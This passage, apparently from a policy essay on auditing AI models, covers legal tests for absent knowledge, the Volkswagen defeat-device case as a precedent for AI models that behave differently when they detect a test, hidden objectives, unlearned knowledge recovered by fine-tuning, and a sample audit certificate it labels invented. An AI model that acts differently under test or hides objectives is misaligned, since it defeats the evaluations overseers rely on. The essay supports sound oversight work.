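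The internal rule comes closest to what the legislator wants, and it is checkable because it replaces "absent" with "not recoverable by these methods within this budget". The five-point margin allows for chance. If two models both lack the knowledge and each has about a 30% chance of answering any of 1,000 independent questions correctly, their scores will differ by four points or less about 95% of the time. However, the comparison model is expensive, and the rule doesn't cover an attacker who trains the model for longer or gives it the missing documents.

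The three forms can support each other. For deleted data, a law could require the developer to retrain on a dataset without the record, with extraction tests to look for copies the developer missed. For hidden objectives, a law could ban deliberately training one into a model, which investigators could check by examining data and code and interviewing staff. It could separately limit harmful dispositions, which they could measure in the model's outputs. A ban on goals represented inside the model would have to wait for better tools.

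Whichever form the rule takes, somebody has to decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that providers now make many of these decisions themselves without having to disclose them, and proposes a public taxonomy of the choices. The taxonomy would make the choices visible without dictating them, which would help regulators compare companies. But a requirement about a model's internals also needs a pass mark that the company didn't choose.

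### The precedent of defeat devices

Car regulators have already had to use output tests to enforce rules about how a car works internally. EU law bans defeat devices, which it defines as elements of a car's design that sense conditions such as speed or temperature and respond by making the emission controls less effective in normal driving. American law has a similar ban. Regulators mainly checked new models by measuring exhaust gases during a standard laboratory test.

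Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on during the tests and weakened them on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this, because the software weakened the controls only when it did not detect a test.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by changing the test conditions. In a study published in 2014, they measured the emissions of three diesel cars while driving them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, showing that a diesel car could comply on the road.

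These measurements proved that the cars polluted too much, but not that they contained a defeat device. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator ran further tests and still found excess emissions. The company admitted using the device in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next models without an explanation. American rules already required manufacturers to disclose software that alters emission controls, but Volkswagen had left this software out of its applications for approval.

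The case supports combining both kinds of evidence. More realistic output tests found the violation, the manufacturer explained it under pressure from a regulator that could withhold approval, and investigators could then check the software to confirm the explanation. The EU later added road tests and required manufacturers to document for regulators how their emission controls behave in different conditions. An equivalent AI rule could forbid developers from making a model behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors would compare the model's behaviour in obvious and realistic tests, then examine the training data and the model itself for the cause of any difference.

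The comparison between defeat devices and AI has two limits. First, engineers can read a car's software. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues searched about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. A neural network has no comparable line of code for an inspector to find. Second, a defeat device must change what the car does on the road, so a sufficiently realistic output test can reveal its effects, whereas a patient's record in a model's weights may never affect a reply.

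### Does a property matter if it never shows in outputs?

A developer could object that such a record is therefore harmless. Models affect people through their outputs, so an ability a model never uses or a text it never recites does no damage. Output tests are also cheaper than inspecting the model's internals, and they don't expose trade secrets.

The objection assumes that the model will keep its current filters and refusals. But somebody may steal the weights, a customer may fine-tune the model, or the developer may publish it or remove a filter. The resulting system can then produce outputs that the original never did.

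A simple calculation shows why output tests can't settle the matter. Let *a* be the chance that the public service gives away a dangerous method this year, *q* the chance that somebody gets an unrestricted copy of the model, and *r* the chance that this person can then recover the method. If the chances are small, the total is roughly

$$a + qr$$

Suppose *q* is 2% and *r* is 90%. The second term is then 1.8%, and collecting more clean replies from the public service doesn't change it. The auditor can learn something about *r* by fine-tuning a copy.

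This answer to the objection is strong for dangerous capabilities. Unlearned knowledge often comes back after a little fine-tuning, so *r* can be high. The answer also works for personal data that someone could read directly from stolen weights.

Under the Munich court's reading, a filter is no defence for the copy of a song in a model's weights. The objection is still a reasonable argument about what copyright law should be, because the songwriter may lose little if a filter reliably keeps the song from the public.

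The objection is weaker for hidden objectives, because a goal that could never influence any output would hardly count as a goal. People worry about objectives that will influence outputs later, in situations the auditor didn't test.

The objection succeeds against a rule that forbids every trace. Training on a record might leave a tiny change in the weights from which nobody could recover anything, even with unlimited access to the model, so removing that change would protect no one. The EDPB's standard avoids this problem by considering only means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

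Deep access can increase *q*, since every extra person or machine with a copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft. An auditor who works on the developer's own secured machines can estimate *r* without increasing *q* much.

### What an honest certificate could say

The example conclusion for AAL-1 is that the auditor found no evidence of a capability. Readers can't tell from this how likely the auditor was to find the capability if the model had it. A better certificate for a hacking capability might read as follows (all details are invented).

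> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, we tested the model whose weights have the hash in the annex. Its filters were off, and we trained a copy not to refuse. We did not get the model to take over any of 20 test networks. We made ten attempts on each, spending up to $1,000 per attempt and using the prompts, tools and demonstrations in the annex. We repeated the tests after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The same methods uncovered a hidden hacking ability in 28 of 30 models known to have one. If this model resembles those, our methods would uncover such an ability at least 80% of the time, with 95% confidence. We assume that the developer's machines ran the weights we specified and reported the results truthfully. We do not certify that the model lacks the ability, because better tools, further training or a skilled human partner might bring it out. This certificate expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier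 if the developer changes the weights or a new method uncovers the ability in the two models where ours failed.

A reader who started with even odds that the model was hiding the ability could use the 80% figure to lower that probability to about 17%, assuming the methods raise no false alarms.

For deleted data, the certificate should specify the unlearning procedure, the committed dataset and whether the auditor searched for paraphrases. For a song, it should give the length of passage that counts as a copy and the highest probability the auditor measured for any such passage. For a hidden objective, it should specify whether the auditor looked for a disposition, a represented goal or evidence of deliberate training, and list the suspected objectives tested.

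The expiry conditions may be the hardest part to agree on. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how much a model must change before auditors have to reassess it. The safest rule would end the certificate whenever the weights change at all. A company that updates its model weekly would then need a weekly audit, so a regulator would probably have to allow small updates and require a shorter set of tests after each one.
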